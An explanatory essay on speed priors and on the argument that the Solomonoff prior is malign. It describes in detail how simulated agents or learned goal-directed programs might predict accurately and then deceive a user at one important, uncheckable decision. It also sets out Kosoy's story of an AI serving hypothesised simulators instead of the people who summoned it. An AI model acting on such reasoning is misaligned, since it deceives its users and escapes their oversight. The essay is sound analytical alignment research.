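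The opposing view is that a prior is a tool for a reasoner, and every actual reasoner has to finish its calculations. A hypothesis that takes 10^41 steps to make a prediction is useless to someone who needs the prediction tomorrow. Putnam's argument strengthens this objection, because the guarantees that make M attractive don't hold for anything we can build. Each computable approximation fails on some computable sequences, and two approximations can fail on different ones, so they may continue to disagree however much data they share. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a forum post, raises the question of whether universal induction is ideal reasoning or only a good enough approximation to it.

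Believing a hypothesis and calculating with it are separate activities. An astronomer can believe that a planet consists of particles that obey quantum mechanics and still predict its orbit by treating it as a single point. The amount of computation needed to simulate every particle is a good reason not to try, but it isn't evidence that the particles don't exist. Similarly, a person with limited time can accept that the universal prior is right to ignore running time and still spend little effort on slow hypotheses. This argument defends the prior as a standard for beliefs, but it doesn't show that a predictor someone builds would behave like the prior. Such a predictor will leave out most slow programs, whether or not its designers think they should count.

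Someone who holds the first view, that the truth doesn't depend on how hard it is to compute, also needs a separate reason for allowing processes that take 2↑↑↑5 steps but excluding those that take infinitely many. The universal prior does not penalize any finite number of steps, but it excludes every process that no computer could carry out. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a hypothetical alien who claims to own a device that answers questions beyond the reach of any program. The universal prior would give this claim a probability of zero, whereas a sensible person would give it a small positive one. A version of universal induction that could describe more than programs can compute would face the same problem with a still more powerful device. One commenter replied that if such a device existed, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it does. That may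 be reasonable, but it means revising the prior after seeing the device.

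## Priors that charge for running time

A prior that penalizes running time must specify how the penalty grows with the number of steps. If a universe program takes 10^41 steps, a logarithmic penalty is equivalent to making the program about 17 bytes longer, but some other penalties are large enough to rule it out.

Suppose a universe program is 128 bits long and takes 10^41 steps to output the data. Xu guessed that this length, 16 bytes, might be enough for a Game of Life universe. The program's weight in the universal prior is 2^-128, whatever its running time.

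### Levin's complexity and universal search

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that combines length and time. A program's cost is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and the Levin complexity of some data, written Kt, is the lowest cost of any program that outputs them:

Kt(x) = min over programs p of [ l(p) + log₂ t(p, x) ]

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to output x. The base-2 logarithm of 10^41 is about 136, so the example program's total is 128 + 136 = 264 bits. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the total, as does making the program one bit longer.

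That exchange rate comes from a method of searching for programs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes a version that he thinks may be the one Levin had in mind in a two-page paper. The searcher sets a limit of T steps and gives each program of length l at most 2^-l × T of them. If no program produces the right answer, the searcher doubles T and starts again. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes once T reaches about 10^9, because 2^20 is about a million. A program of length l that needs t steps finishes once T reaches 2^l × t, and the base-2 logarithm of 2^l × t is l + log₂ t. Levin complexity is therefore, to within a few bits, the logarithm of the time the search takes to find a program that produces the data.

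The search works for any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If some program solves every instance of a problem, the search is slower than that program by at most a constant factor, however large the instances become. That factor is about 2^l for a program of l bits, which is about a million for 20 bits and 3 × 10^38 for 128 bits.

The search needs T to reach about 3 × 10^79 to run the example program to the end. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would take about 10^44 times the present age of the universe to do this. A search the size of the evolution anchor, 10^41 steps in all, would run the program for only about 300 steps. If we count a FLOP as a step, the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP that Google used to train PaLM would not run even the program's first step, because that much computation reaches only programs of up to about 81 bits. A reasoner who searches this way never learns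 what the universe program predicts, whatever weight a prior assigns to it.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Levin complexity ranks programs but is not itself a prior. Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into one, first in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and then in *The Speed Prior* (2002). He postulated that the total prior probability of all the data that the most efficient method of computing everything cannot produce within t steps should be inversely proportional to t.

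The method he had in mind, which he called FAST, runs programs in phases. In phase i it runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of length l 2^(i−l) steps. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so to satisfy the postulate Schmidhuber gave each phase half the probability of its predecessor. The speed prior of a string x is then

S(x) = Σ 2^−i × Sᵢ(x), summed over the phases i = 1, 2, 3, …

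where Sᵢ(x) adds up 2^−l(p) for every program p whose output in phase i begins with x.

An equivalent definition uses coin tosses. The computation starts with a budget of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads. Whenever the machine reads the next bit of its program, another toss supplies the bit and the remaining budget halves. The computation stops once it exceeds its budget. S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Every run ends, but the average running time is infinite, because each doubling of the starting budget is half as likely as the last and so adds the same amount to the average.

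The example program appears only if 128 tosses match its bits, which has a probability of 2^-128. Reading those bits halves the step budget 128 times. To have 10^41 steps left, the computation must start with at least 3 × 10^79, so the first 264 tosses must all land tails. That has a probability of 2^-264, which makes the combined probability 2^-392.

The program's length counts twice here, once for its bits and once for the halved budget. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) prove that this holds generally. Up to a constant factor, the speed prior gives a program of length l and running time t the weight 2^(−2l)/t. They call this form S_Fast. They also introduce a second prior, S_Kt, in which length counts once and the weight is 2^(−l)/t. This equals 2 to the power of −(l + log₂ t), and l + log₂ t is Levin's measure of a program's length and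 running time combined.

The table gives the weight of the 128-bit program for three running times. The second time is roughly the molecular estimate of evolution's computation, and the third is Lloyd's figure for the observable universe.

| Running time in steps | Universal prior | S_Kt | Schmidhuber's speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | 2^-128 | 2^-264 | 2^-392 |
| 10^60 | 2^-128 | 2^-327 | 2^-455 |
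| 10^120 | 2^-128 | 2^-527 | 2^-655 |

From the first row to the last, the running time grows by a factor of 10^79, while the penalty grows by 262 bits, or about 33 bytes. Uncertainty of dozens of orders of magnitude about how much computation evolution needed therefore makes a program's effective length uncertain by a few dozen bytes.

A prediction depends only on how a program's weight compares with the weights of others that output the same data, so these weights can matter despite being very small. Suppose a rival program needs only a million steps, which adds a penalty of 20 bits under the priors that charge for time. Under the universal prior, the rival outweighs the universe program only if it is shorter than 128 bits. The limit rises to 244 bits under S_Kt and 186 bits under Schmidhuber's prior, which counts each bit of length twice and so makes time count for half as much in the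 comparison. So although his prior gives the universe program a much smaller weight than S_Kt does, it penalizes the program less relative to a longer, faster rival.

### Charging for every step

A penalty proportional to running time, instead of to its logarithm, would be far larger. At one bit per step, the example program's penalty would be 10^41 bits. At a billionth of a bit per step, it would still be 10^32 bits.

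Any data can also come from a program that simply contains them. For the million bytes of observations that Xu imagines someone feeding into the prior, such a program is about eight million bits long and takes a similar number of steps. With a one-bit penalty for each step, its total is about 16 million bits, far less than the universe program's. Nobody could ever collect enough data to reverse this ranking.

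A prior with a linear penalty on running time would exclude universes with evolved agents, but it would also exclude any regularity that takes work to calculate. Writing down a decimal digit takes about 3.3 bits. If each step of computation adds a penalty of one bit, a law of nature that takes more than a few steps to calculate each digit gets less weight than a list of the digits already observed, even though the list predicts nothing. A smaller penalty only raises the number of steps at which this happens.

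Some people have considered setting a fixed limit on computation and discarding every hypothesis that exceeds it. The post *Efficient Induction* rejects this because hypotheses that describe larger universes require more computation, so the limit would rule out some hypotheses just because their universes are too large.

The same complaint applies, more mildly, to the logarithmic charge. The ordinary hypothesis that our universe began with the Big Bang and followed its laws until now is also a universe program. It takes 10^120 steps, so its charge for time is about 399 bits, compared with 136 bits for a small universe that produces intelligence in 10^41 steps. The charge favors small universes, whether they are strange or like our own.

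The 399-bit figure is also for a quantum computer, since Lloyd counted elementary quantum operations. Speed priors measure time on an ordinary universal machine, where general methods for simulating quantum systems need roughly twice as many steps for every particle added. A logarithmic penalty therefore grows by about one bit per particle. For a universe that Lloyd estimated to hold 10^90 bits, the penalty could be on the order of 10^90 bits, which is far too large, as a linear penalty would be. Either the speed prior is wrong about our universe, or it should measure time on a quantum computer, or our universe doesn't do all the computation that quantum mechanics seems to require, which is the option Schmidhuber chose.

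The charge also depends on the choice of universal machine. Filan and colleagues assume that their reference machine can simulate any other ordinary machine with only a polynomial slowdown. A machine that needed the square of the number of steps would take 10^82 steps instead of 10^41, which would double the charge for time from 136 bits to 272.

### How well speed priors predict

The universal prior's total error on any computable sequence stays below 0.69 times the length of the shortest program for it. The same argument works for a speed prior, with the program's length replaced by the full penalty the prior assigns to the program. In the example, the limit on the total error rises from about 89 under the universal prior to 183 under S_Kt and 272 under Schmidhuber's prior.

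These limits are no longer constant, because the running time includes the steps needed for each new symbol, and every doubling of it adds 0.69 to the limit. If the program takes n² steps to print n symbols, its running time quadruples whenever the data double in length. The total error can then keep growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Filan and colleagues prove this logarithmic bound for both priors, for any sequence that some program prints in polynomial time. The example program takes its 10^41 steps before printing the first symbol, so if each later symbol takes only a few steps, the limit hardly changes during the first million symbols.

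Random data separate the two priors. Suppose L is the total loss of someone who knows the true probabilities, such as the expected number of wrong guesses. Filan and colleagues show that a predictor using S_Kt does worse by at most

2D + 2√(L × D)

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of symbols. This requires that some program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, to within a constant factor. Take a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The informed person always guesses heads and is wrong about 400,000 times. If D were 100, a predictor using S_Kt would make at most about 12,850 further mistakes, or 1.3% of the tosses, and this share shrinks toward zero as the tosses continue.

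The same proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior. A program that reproduces random data has to contain roughly one bit for each bit of randomness in them, and his prior counts those bits twice. D then includes a term that grows in proportion to the length of the data, so the formula allows mistakes on a fixed share of the symbols forever. Schmidhuber had shown that his prior predicts well when the data come from a source like the prior itself. Filan and colleagues suspect that no such result holds for random data in general, but they have not proved this.

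### What the priors cost to compute

Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable, meaning that a program can calculate them to any chosen accuracy. The calculation runs FAST phase by phase, adds up the weights of the programs that produce the data, and stops once the remaining phases can't change the total by more than the allowed error.

In Schmidhuber's prior, the phases after phase k add at most 2^-k in total, so the sum converges quickly. Suppose the universe program supplies most of the weight of some data x, so that S(x) is about 2^-392. Computing S(x) to within 1% then takes 399 phases. Filan and colleagues count 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2 steps for the first k phases, which is about 10^123 steps for k = 399, a thousand times Lloyd's figure for the universe.

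The only guarantee given for S_Kt is that the phases after k add less than 2/(k + 1) in total. Many long programs that finish quickly could each add a little, and S_Kt does not suppress them by discounting length twice. For the same accuracy and program, the calculation takes about 7 × 10^81 phases, each roughly twice as long as the one before.

In general, approximating Schmidhuber's version of the prior takes time exponential in the length of the data, and approximating S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. If the data come from a program that runs in polynomial time, these fall to polynomial and exponential time. The polynomial time can still be impractical, because it includes a constant factor of roughly 2^(2l) for a program of l bits, which is about 10^77 for a 128-bit program.

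No program can approximate either prior in polynomial time on all data. The proof adapts Putnam's argument. If such a program existed, a sequence that contradicts its every prediction could also be computed in polynomial time. The prior should predict that sequence correctly after a few mistakes, so the program could not be approximating it.

Predicting in reasonable time therefore requires a compromise. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk constructed a predictor that runs in polynomial time, but its designer must decide in advance how many bits a hypothesis may use and how many steps it may take. Filan and colleagues point out that it can miss patterns that take longer to compute than the chosen polynomial allows.

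Schmidhuber's practical systems search through short programs. An early one, nearly identical to the coin-tossing procedure but with an upper limit on running time, looked for programs to set the connection strengths of a small artificial neural network. On several toy problems, the resulting networks generalized to new examples better than networks trained by ordinary methods. *The New AI* describes a later system, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which keeps the programs that solved earlier tasks and lets new programs reuse them. On a personal computer, it took about 0.3 days to learn to print a string of 1s followed by equally many 2s. Within a few more days it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 30 disks, the puzzle takes more than a billion moves.

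Reusing earlier solutions reduces the penalty for length, because a new program can call an old one instead of spelling it out. Reuse would not help much with the example, because running the program still takes 10^41 steps even for someone who already has it. These systems approximate induction over fast programs, and they cannot test any universe with an evolutionary history.

### What the speed prior predicts about our universe

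Schmidhuber also proposed that our universe is a sample from the speed prior. He assumed that a deterministic program computes everything that happens, a stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, which is that some program computes the probabilities. He argued that whoever runs such a program, whom he calls the "Great Programmer", probably has limited resources. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he compares this to the files on a personal computer. Most took microseconds to compute, a few took hours, and very few took days.

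Schmidhuber's predictions go well beyond what the universal prior implies. The first is about how long the universe will last. Each phase of FAST is half as probable as the last, so the chance that our universe's history extends into the next phase is at most one half. If the work needed to compute the universe grows in proportion to its age, the probability that it will last 2^n times longer than it already has is at most 2^-n, or about one in a thousand for a thousand times longer. Schmidhuber acknowledged that this prediction differs from mainstream physics and that nobody can verify it. He also allowed an exception if the universe's early states were much harder to compute than its later ones.

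He also predicted that nothing in physics is truly random. A random event needs another bit of program, and each bit halves both the program's probability and its remaining time, so a universe with endless random events would have a probability of zero. By his account, when a neutron decays or physicists measure the linked spins of two distant particles, the outcomes must come from a fast pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output only looks random, as the digits of pi do. Schmidhuber urged physicists to reexamine their data for patterns left by such a generator.

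He admits that failure to find a pattern would be only weak evidence against the prediction. The second billion bits of pi look random to anyone who doesn't know where they come from. Physicists see only some of the events, which makes a pattern harder to recognize, and the program might even be arranged so that its inhabitants can't find the generator. In *The New AI* he calls the prediction verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within any fixed time. He suggests that evidence may be lacking because few people have looked for it.

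His most testable prediction is that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would need computing resources that grow exponentially. In the lecture he allows that some kinds may succeed, such as machines that simulate other quantum systems, but not the general-purpose ones that people hope will break codes. A quantum computer that broke large codes would be strong evidence against a speed prior defined on ordinary machines. He also predicts that algorithms that depend on truly random inputs will not scale well in practice.

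The predictions are only as good as the assumption that somebody runs our universe on a machine with limited computing resources. Files on a personal computer take little time to compute because the people who made them would not wait long, but we have no comparable knowledge about where universes come from. One can accept a speed prior as a practical rule for predicting data and still reject all these claims about physics. The error bounds that Filan and colleagues prove require only that the process generating the data be efficient, whatever the reason.

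### Evolved agents under a speed prior

Xu thinks a speed prior might weaken the argument that evolved agents could influence predictions, because a program that produces the data directly doesn't have to run the agents' universe.

A logarithmic charge, though, adds few bits for the extra work. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* points out that if the work needed to compute a universe grows in proportion to its age, somebody inside that universe can run FAST and compute other universes only a constant factor more slowly than the original machine would. Suppose the agents' physics takes 10^20 steps for each step of the computation they perform. That factor adds 66 bits once, however much data the agents predict. The agents could still outweigh a direct program that was hundreds of bits longer, but the charge would probably make them irrelevant if the direct program were of similar length.

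Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, thinks the problem remains under a speed prior for a different reason. She regards the details of universal induction as inessential and thinks the problem arises for any sufficiently capable reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Such a reasoner has to explain what the laws of nature are and also why it sees what it sees from its particular position. A hypothesis in which simulators chose to focus on that position may explain this in fewer bits.

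The reasoner also doesn't have to simulate the simulators' universe. Kosoy grants that nobody could predict such a universe in detail, but thinks a powerful enough mind could estimate what civilizations in simple universes tend to be like and what they would want. If she is right, the 10^41 steps don't matter, because the hypothesis refers to an evolutionary history without running it. It is unclear how much a reasoner could learn this way. Estimating the typical goals of unknown civilizations may be far harder than she supposes, and a vague estimate would give the simulators little control over any particular prediction.

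A third argument, from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, concerns goal-directed processes that did not evolve in a simulated universe. His post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* is included in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong list of posts on this debate. As *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* summarizes the argument, when the tasks are varied enough, priors that favor short programs and priors that favor fast ones both select for programs that learn. Storing a separate solution for every task takes more space than storing one procedure that works out each solution as needed. Such a procedure searches for whatever does well by some standard, which may differ from the one its designers intended.

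The opposing claim in the same post is that deception takes extra computation. To appear cooperative while pursuing its own goal, a program has to work out both how to reach that goal and what its designers want, in addition to doing the task itself. A large enough penalty on running time might rule out such programs. Hubinger has written that favoring speed probably improves safety on balance, but doubts it would be enough on its own.

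His argument applies only partly to universe programs. It concerns circuits, which are networks of logic gates whose size limits the total work they can do, whereas a short program can run a loop for 10^41 steps. The learners he describes need nothing like an evolutionary history, so a penalty on running time barely affects them. If such learners exist, a speed prior can contain goal-directed programs, but this doesn't make those programs any more likely to contain evolved agents with an interest in our universe.

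## Whether free running time lets evolved agents influence predictions

Even if a short program produces evolved agents and loses no weight for the steps this takes, the agents might not affect anyone's predictions. Christiano argued in 2016 that they would, and Xu develops his argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. We can set out the argument as five premises, some of which have nothing to do with running time.

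1. Some short program simulates a universe in which intelligence could evolve. Free running time doesn't help here, because the laws, the starting state and the output rule all take bits to specify.
2. The program runs for long enough. Free running time fully supports this premise. Whether evolution needs 10^41 steps or 10^120, the program keeps its weight.
3. Intelligence does evolve there. Free running time covers the waiting, however many hard steps lie on the way. It doesn't help if the laws or the starting state rule intelligence out.
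4. The agents work out which output rules might be reading their universe, and control what those rules read. They have plenty of time to think, but more time doesn't reveal the rule or bring the right place within their reach.
5. They want to influence people elsewhere who use the prior, and want it enough to pay for it. Running time has no bearing on their motives.

The conclusion also requires the agents' program to be about as short as the other programs that predict the same data, though it doesn't have to be short in absolute terms.

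Xu invents a programming language called python^10 to explain how the shortest description of our universe could involve simulating another universe. Outside quotation marks, python^10 ignores any letter that isn't repeated ten times in a row. It also has Python's "exec" command, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any long program in python^10 is therefore to write "exec" with each letter repeated ten times and put normal Python in the quotes. Such programs lack any safety feature that python^10 has and Python doesn't. Similarly, a program might need fewer bits to run a simpler universe and point to its inhabitants' simulation of us than to describe our universe directly.

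In Xu's example of an output rule that agents could control, a program simulates our universe and, starting in the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could decide what it prints by moving iron. But the program is so long that this would give us almost no influence over predictions, so agents who wanted influence would look for rules with short descriptions. In the Game of Life, they might control a cell that was alive in the starting pattern.

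Agents can also choose which predictions to get right. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favors the agents' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. Agents who ignored everything else would then concentrate their efforts by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which has the same effect as making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter. A reviewer of the post complained that nobody had made the necessary counts of how many universes full of agents fit into programs below a certain length and how many users of the prior fit into programs below another.

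Xu argues that a program that predicts accurately and then turns on its user needs no extra bits to specify that change, because the agents inside it think of the strategy themselves, for the same reasons that anyone seeking influence might. Free running time helps the argument most here, since evolution and deliberation take many steps to work out a strategy that would otherwise take bits to spell out.

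### What it would cost the agents

The prior doesn't give a program less weight for running longer, but the agents have to use their own resources for any computing they do. Xu calls this the computational burden. To influence a decision in another universe, the agents have to find out that somebody there uses the prior, which version they use, and what data they have given it. That means simulating other universes with resources the agents could have used for things they value in their own, so they might decide it isn't worth it.

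Agents in a universe like ours could not exactly simulate a universe the size of their own. By Lloyd's estimate, this would take about as many operations as all the matter around them could have done since the Big Bang.

Xu replies that the work required is roughly fixed, while the number of universes the agents could influence is large. This is only partly convincing. The agents need to work out the theory only once, but they would have to simulate each civilization, or at least each kind of civilization, separately. Xu concedes that the work grows if the way people use the prior depends on the precise details of their history. He also discusses a defense based on this, in which users let a very precise historical fact decide which universal machine they use. Agents who couldn't simulate that history wouldn't know which version of the prior to target.

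In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth quotes a suggestion from the computer engineer Wei Dai that avoids much of the computing. If the agents' universe has the same laws as the user's, they could build physical copies of the user's planet, with hidden nanobots to alter events at the right moment. Matter in the copies would obey the laws of physics without anyone having to calculate them. Dai imagines a trillion copies, which would weigh as much as three million Suns, a small fraction of the weight of the stars in one galaxy. The agents would still need to know what the original planet was like at some point in its history.

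Agents in a small universe face a more basic limit, since any computer they build may be too small to simulate a larger universe at all. A universe that ran for only 10^41 steps couldn't contain a detailed simulation of one like ours. But this limit applies only to small universes, and the prior gives them no more weight than it gives large universes with equally short programs. Xu expects agents in universes with a lot of computing power to predict simpler universes fairly easily.

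Agents in a Game of Life universe would have to simulate our quantum physics classically, which could take something like 2^(10^90) steps if our universe holds 10^90 bits, as Lloyd estimated. The grid can run for that many steps, and the output rule can start reading at step 2^10^90, which takes about 24 bits to write in the notation where 9^9^9 takes 17. A prior that halved a program's weight each time its running time doubled would give this program practically no weight. The universal prior has no such penalty, but nobody knows whether any civilization could survive and stay in control for that long.

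Reading speed also matters, because one of the simplest output rules reads a cell at every tick, and no civilization could simulate Earth's next moment in a single tick. Xu replies that the agents could do all the calculations beforehand and then broadcast the results at full speed, since the long preparation does not lengthen their program. But controlling a cell at every tick might be physically impossible, in which case the agents would have to use the simplest place they could control.

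### Predicting someone who uses an uncomputable prior

The writer nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No program can compute the universal prior, so agents living inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who does. Christiano and Xu describe agents who search other universes for people who use the prior, but it isn't clear what these agents would be searching. People in a computable universe must be using a substitute, and influence over the universal prior needn't carry over to the substitute.

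Nostalgebraist expects any substitute for the universal prior that people found useful to prefer fast programs. Nobody can wait forever for an answer, so a practical procedure has to stop running slow programs at some point, and a sensible one would try the fast ones first. It would leave out the agents' program, which simulates galaxies for billions of years before it prints anything. The agents can therefore influence the universal prior, whose users they can't predict, but not a practical procedure, whose users they can. Ignoring running time keeps the agents' program in the universal prior, but it is also a reason for nobody to use that prior.

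The agents face another problem if they simulate a universe where somebody's procedure runs many programs, including their own. Their copy inside the simulation runs much more slowly than they do, because the simulation also has to compute everything else. If it runs a million times more slowly, then after ten billion years the copy has lived through only ten thousand years. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the procedure reads the agents' output, that moment is far in the agents' own past, and they can no longer change what it read. Nostalgebraist allows that the agents might reason about the future instead of simulating it, but they would have to predict the affairs of another civilization over an extremely long time.

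One reply is that people routinely predict systems they could never simulate. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess which signals officials will trust and where the other nine are weak, without simulating the government. A chess program has the same problem, because it must predict an opponent who is predicting its moves. Some programs handle this by assuming that both players move at random beyond a certain depth, and they still play well. Under this reply, the agents must still predict by a more efficient method than the procedure running them, which is one of nostalgebraist's conditions.

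This condition is demanding because the user's computer has to be powerful enough to run the agents' whole universe up to the time when they act, while the agents have to predict what the user will do with only part of that universe's resources. The two requirements are compatible, because a user who runs every program in turn wastes nearly all of the computation, and clever agents might need far less. But a user with enough computing power to run whole universes would probably live in a much larger universe than the agents do, and might be very hard for them to predict.

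The debate under the post then turned to whether it is harmless to treat the agents as if they could compute the prior. Nostalgebraist compares this simplification to ignoring the thin layer of slow air around an airplane wing. The layer takes up almost none of the space, but leaving it out makes the calculated forces on the wing badly wrong. If each simulated user's approximation contains agents who make a still cruder approximation, and so on, the errors might stay small or might grow until the result is useless.

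Others pointed to reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines equipped with the same device. They answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false, which allows a consistent description of agents and predictors who reason about each other. One commenter suspected that in this setting the agents could send only noise, since agents who can see a prediction about themselves can always do the opposite. Another replied that this happens only in special cases. If the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with the prediction, the prediction has conveyed 99 bits. The first commenter asked for a formal model of the whole situation, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

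### Whether agents can learn the output rule

Even agents with unlimited time might never find out how their program produces its output. A common definition of the universal prior uses a machine that computes on work tapes and writes to an output tape it can never read. Agents who evolve on the work tapes can study their physics as long as they like, but nothing on the output tape ever affects them. If they worked out the rest of the machine, including that it has 80 instructions, they still wouldn't know whether each instruction writes a 0, a 1 or nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 10^38, and no experiment can rule any of them out, however long it runs.

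On this view, changing a special-looking spot in the agents' universe is no more likely to affect the output than changing anything else, so agents who accepted this would have little reason to try. Any who tried anyway would be acting on a superstition, and a program would need extra bits to give them the right one.

The defenders answer that the agents don't have to know the rule. Xu suggests that they could send the same message through many plausible places at once, concentrating on those with the simplest descriptions. Their influence then depends on the total weight of the rules that would read their message, compared with the total weight of the rules that happen to read the user's real data. The rules that read the real data also have to single something out, such as one camera on one planet, and nobody built the camera to be easy to find from the laws of physics. Agents could build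 things that are easy to find, like the brightest object in their universe or the pattern with the most copies. They also don't need to know whether a rule reads a signal as 0 or 1. If half of the possible rules read it backwards, the data will rule those out, and the agents lose only one bit.

This answer works if output rules usually pick out features that someone inside the universe would recognize as simple, but not if a typical short rule depends on details of the machine's instructions that correspond to nothing visible inside. Short rules that depend on such details surely exist, but their output would rarely resemble real data, so they would soon stop affecting the prediction. The defenders therefore have the better case on this point, though neither side has measured the weights.

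The time when the agents evolve also matters. A rule that starts reading before they exist will print whatever happens to be there, and the user's data will almost certainly contradict it. So the rule has to start later, but Wyeth credits Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, with noticing that very late times may take many bits to specify. Wyeth concludes that evolution in the agents' universe probably has to be fairly quick.

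An output rule needs 136 bits to pick an arbitrary update among 10^41, which is as many as a speed prior with a logarithmic penalty would add for running that long. So a long running time can also make a program longer under the universal prior, through its output rule. But a few moments have short descriptions, and the agents only need to be ready by one of those. Slow evolution is therefore less of an obstacle than Wyeth suggests, as long as the agents can last until then.

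Another possible rule is to start reading when intelligent life appears. Wyeth thinks such fixes have a different problem, because the program would have to contain a description of intelligence. A program with that description could point directly to the real user in the real universe, without needing agents elsewhere.

### How the accuracy guarantees limit the agents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that something must be wrong with its argument, because universal induction is guaranteed, given enough data, to predict as well as the best program in any world that a program could generate. Every false prediction reduces the weight of the agents' program, so they can't keep an influence that makes predictions less accurate, whichever worlds they specialize in. Enough data should therefore remove that influence, though nobody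 can calculate how much is enough.

If the shortest program for the true data is 1,000 bytes long, the limit on total error means that the prior can give the wrong symbol a probability of one half or more at most about 11,000 times. Agents who tried to mislead their user constantly would soon reach this limit, but it would barely constrain those who wanted to do so only once.

Reviewers of the argument have focused on this. One reply to Wentworth describes agents who predict perfectly until they recognize an important decision whose result the user can never check, and give false predictions only there, so no data ever count against them. Agents could also wait for a decision that nobody can undo, such as which powerful program to run next. The user would then learn about the error too late for the guarantee to help.

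Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but drew a different lesson from it. He thought what matters is whether we can tell the right answer in every kind of case the agents could recognize. If so, we can train the predictor on those cases before relying on it. The other commenter objected that we would also have to find those cases in advance, because the first one we missed might lead to a catastrophe.

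The guarantees also cover only worlds that a program can generate. The universal prior isn't computable, so they don't cover a world whose events depend on its predictions. This happens with AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter that chooses its actions by universal induction, because its actions affect the data it will see next. Wentworth concludes that harmful agents gain lasting influence only where universal induction was already known to break down, and expects that a better theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict would solve both problems. The commenter who raised the lack of feedback doubted this, because the same agents seem to reappear when reflective oracles replace the universal prior, but agreed that the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

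Because the universal prior ignores running time, it includes the agents' program, but it also includes the true program, which outlasts them however long it takes to run. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposed giving up both effects of ignoring running time. His version of induction considers only programs below a fixed length that finish within a fixed number of steps. It can run on a computer, and its errors stay within a limit set by the length of the best program that meets both conditions.

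Critics of the proposal noted that a time limit would normally exclude our own universe, which takes enormous computation to simulate. The remaining programs would be whichever ones predict well quickly, rather than theories of the world. The best of them might be a compact learning procedure with its own goals, which could predict accurately for a long time and stay well within the error limit until it had a useful opportunity to deceive. The commenter answered that he only wanted a predictor that works. A time limit does remove agents that need a long evolutionary history, but another kind of program could still make one well-timed deceptive prediction without exceeding the error limit.

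### Whether the universal prior is essential

Vanessa Kosoy thinks the danger would survive under a speed prior. She makes her case with a story in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A being wakes with no memories, surrounded by wizards who have summoned it to save their world. It wants to help whoever summoned it. It soon learns the world's laws and how to repair the damage, but it keeps wondering why it is itself and not one of the wizards or a village milkmaid. It reasons that civilizations in many simple universes would want to simulate a being in its position, but few would simulate the milkmaid. It concludes that it is in such a simulation and that the simulators are its real summoners, so it serves them instead of the wizards.

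The story of evolved agents influencing predictions doesn't depend on how a prior treats running time. Kosoy thinks theorists use universal induction because it avoids the question of how a limited mind reasons about universes it can't simulate, and that this choice makes the danger look like a quirk of universal induction.

One reader of her review said that no argument about other universes would convince him to stab his family, because he could never be very sure of it. Kosoy answered that he might feel differently if the theory explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. That would require a successful science of other universes, which nobody has begun to build. In the same discussion, she and another commenter considered having an AI stop and ask whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. The commenter noted that this fails if the simulators' hypotheses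 have more than 99.9999999% of the probability. The honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of theirs to have a billionth of the probability.

Wyeth initially doubted the argument but became more sympathetic to it after conversations at a conference on agent foundations. He used to think that the prior's probabilities should track reality, so if it gave serious weight to being in a simulation, we should too, and this wouldn't be an attack. But universal induction doesn't assume that the predictor is a computer located somewhere in the world it predicts. Under the prior, the data might come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so an ordinary hypothesis has to use bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors.

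Wyeth calls the user's universe Predictoria and the agents' universe Adversaria. The agents simulate only places where somebody makes important decisions, so a program for Adversaria needs fewer bits to specify the user's location. However, it needs extra bits to specify the laws and starting state of another universe, and Wyeth can't tell which difference is larger. Running a trillion simulations doesn't resolve this, because picking out one of them takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having so many.

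He also thinks the agents' influence should fade. A program in which the agents interfere at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes. Each one that passes without interference rules out the programs that specified it. The fading could take a very long time, though. Dai also argues that the agents could prevent it by abandoning simulations they have altered and starting new ones from the user's latest unaltered history.

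Free running time matters much more to Wyeth's version than to Kosoy's. Kosoy's reasoner only has to think about evolved civilizations, whereas Adversaria has to produce one by running, since writing intelligence directly into the program would lose the advantage of being short. Several of Wyeth's reservations come from that requirement. Adversaria has to be simple, its evolution has to finish in time, and its inhabitants need enough computing power to run simulations and a strong wish to influence other universes. He compares the argument to reasoning that God must exist because it would be surprising to be a conscious being instead of a rock. He thinks such reasoning carries more weight in universal induction than we might give it, because being inside a robot really would be improbable under the universal prior. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Any robot we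 could build would have to use an approximation, and he doesn't know whether the argument applies to those.
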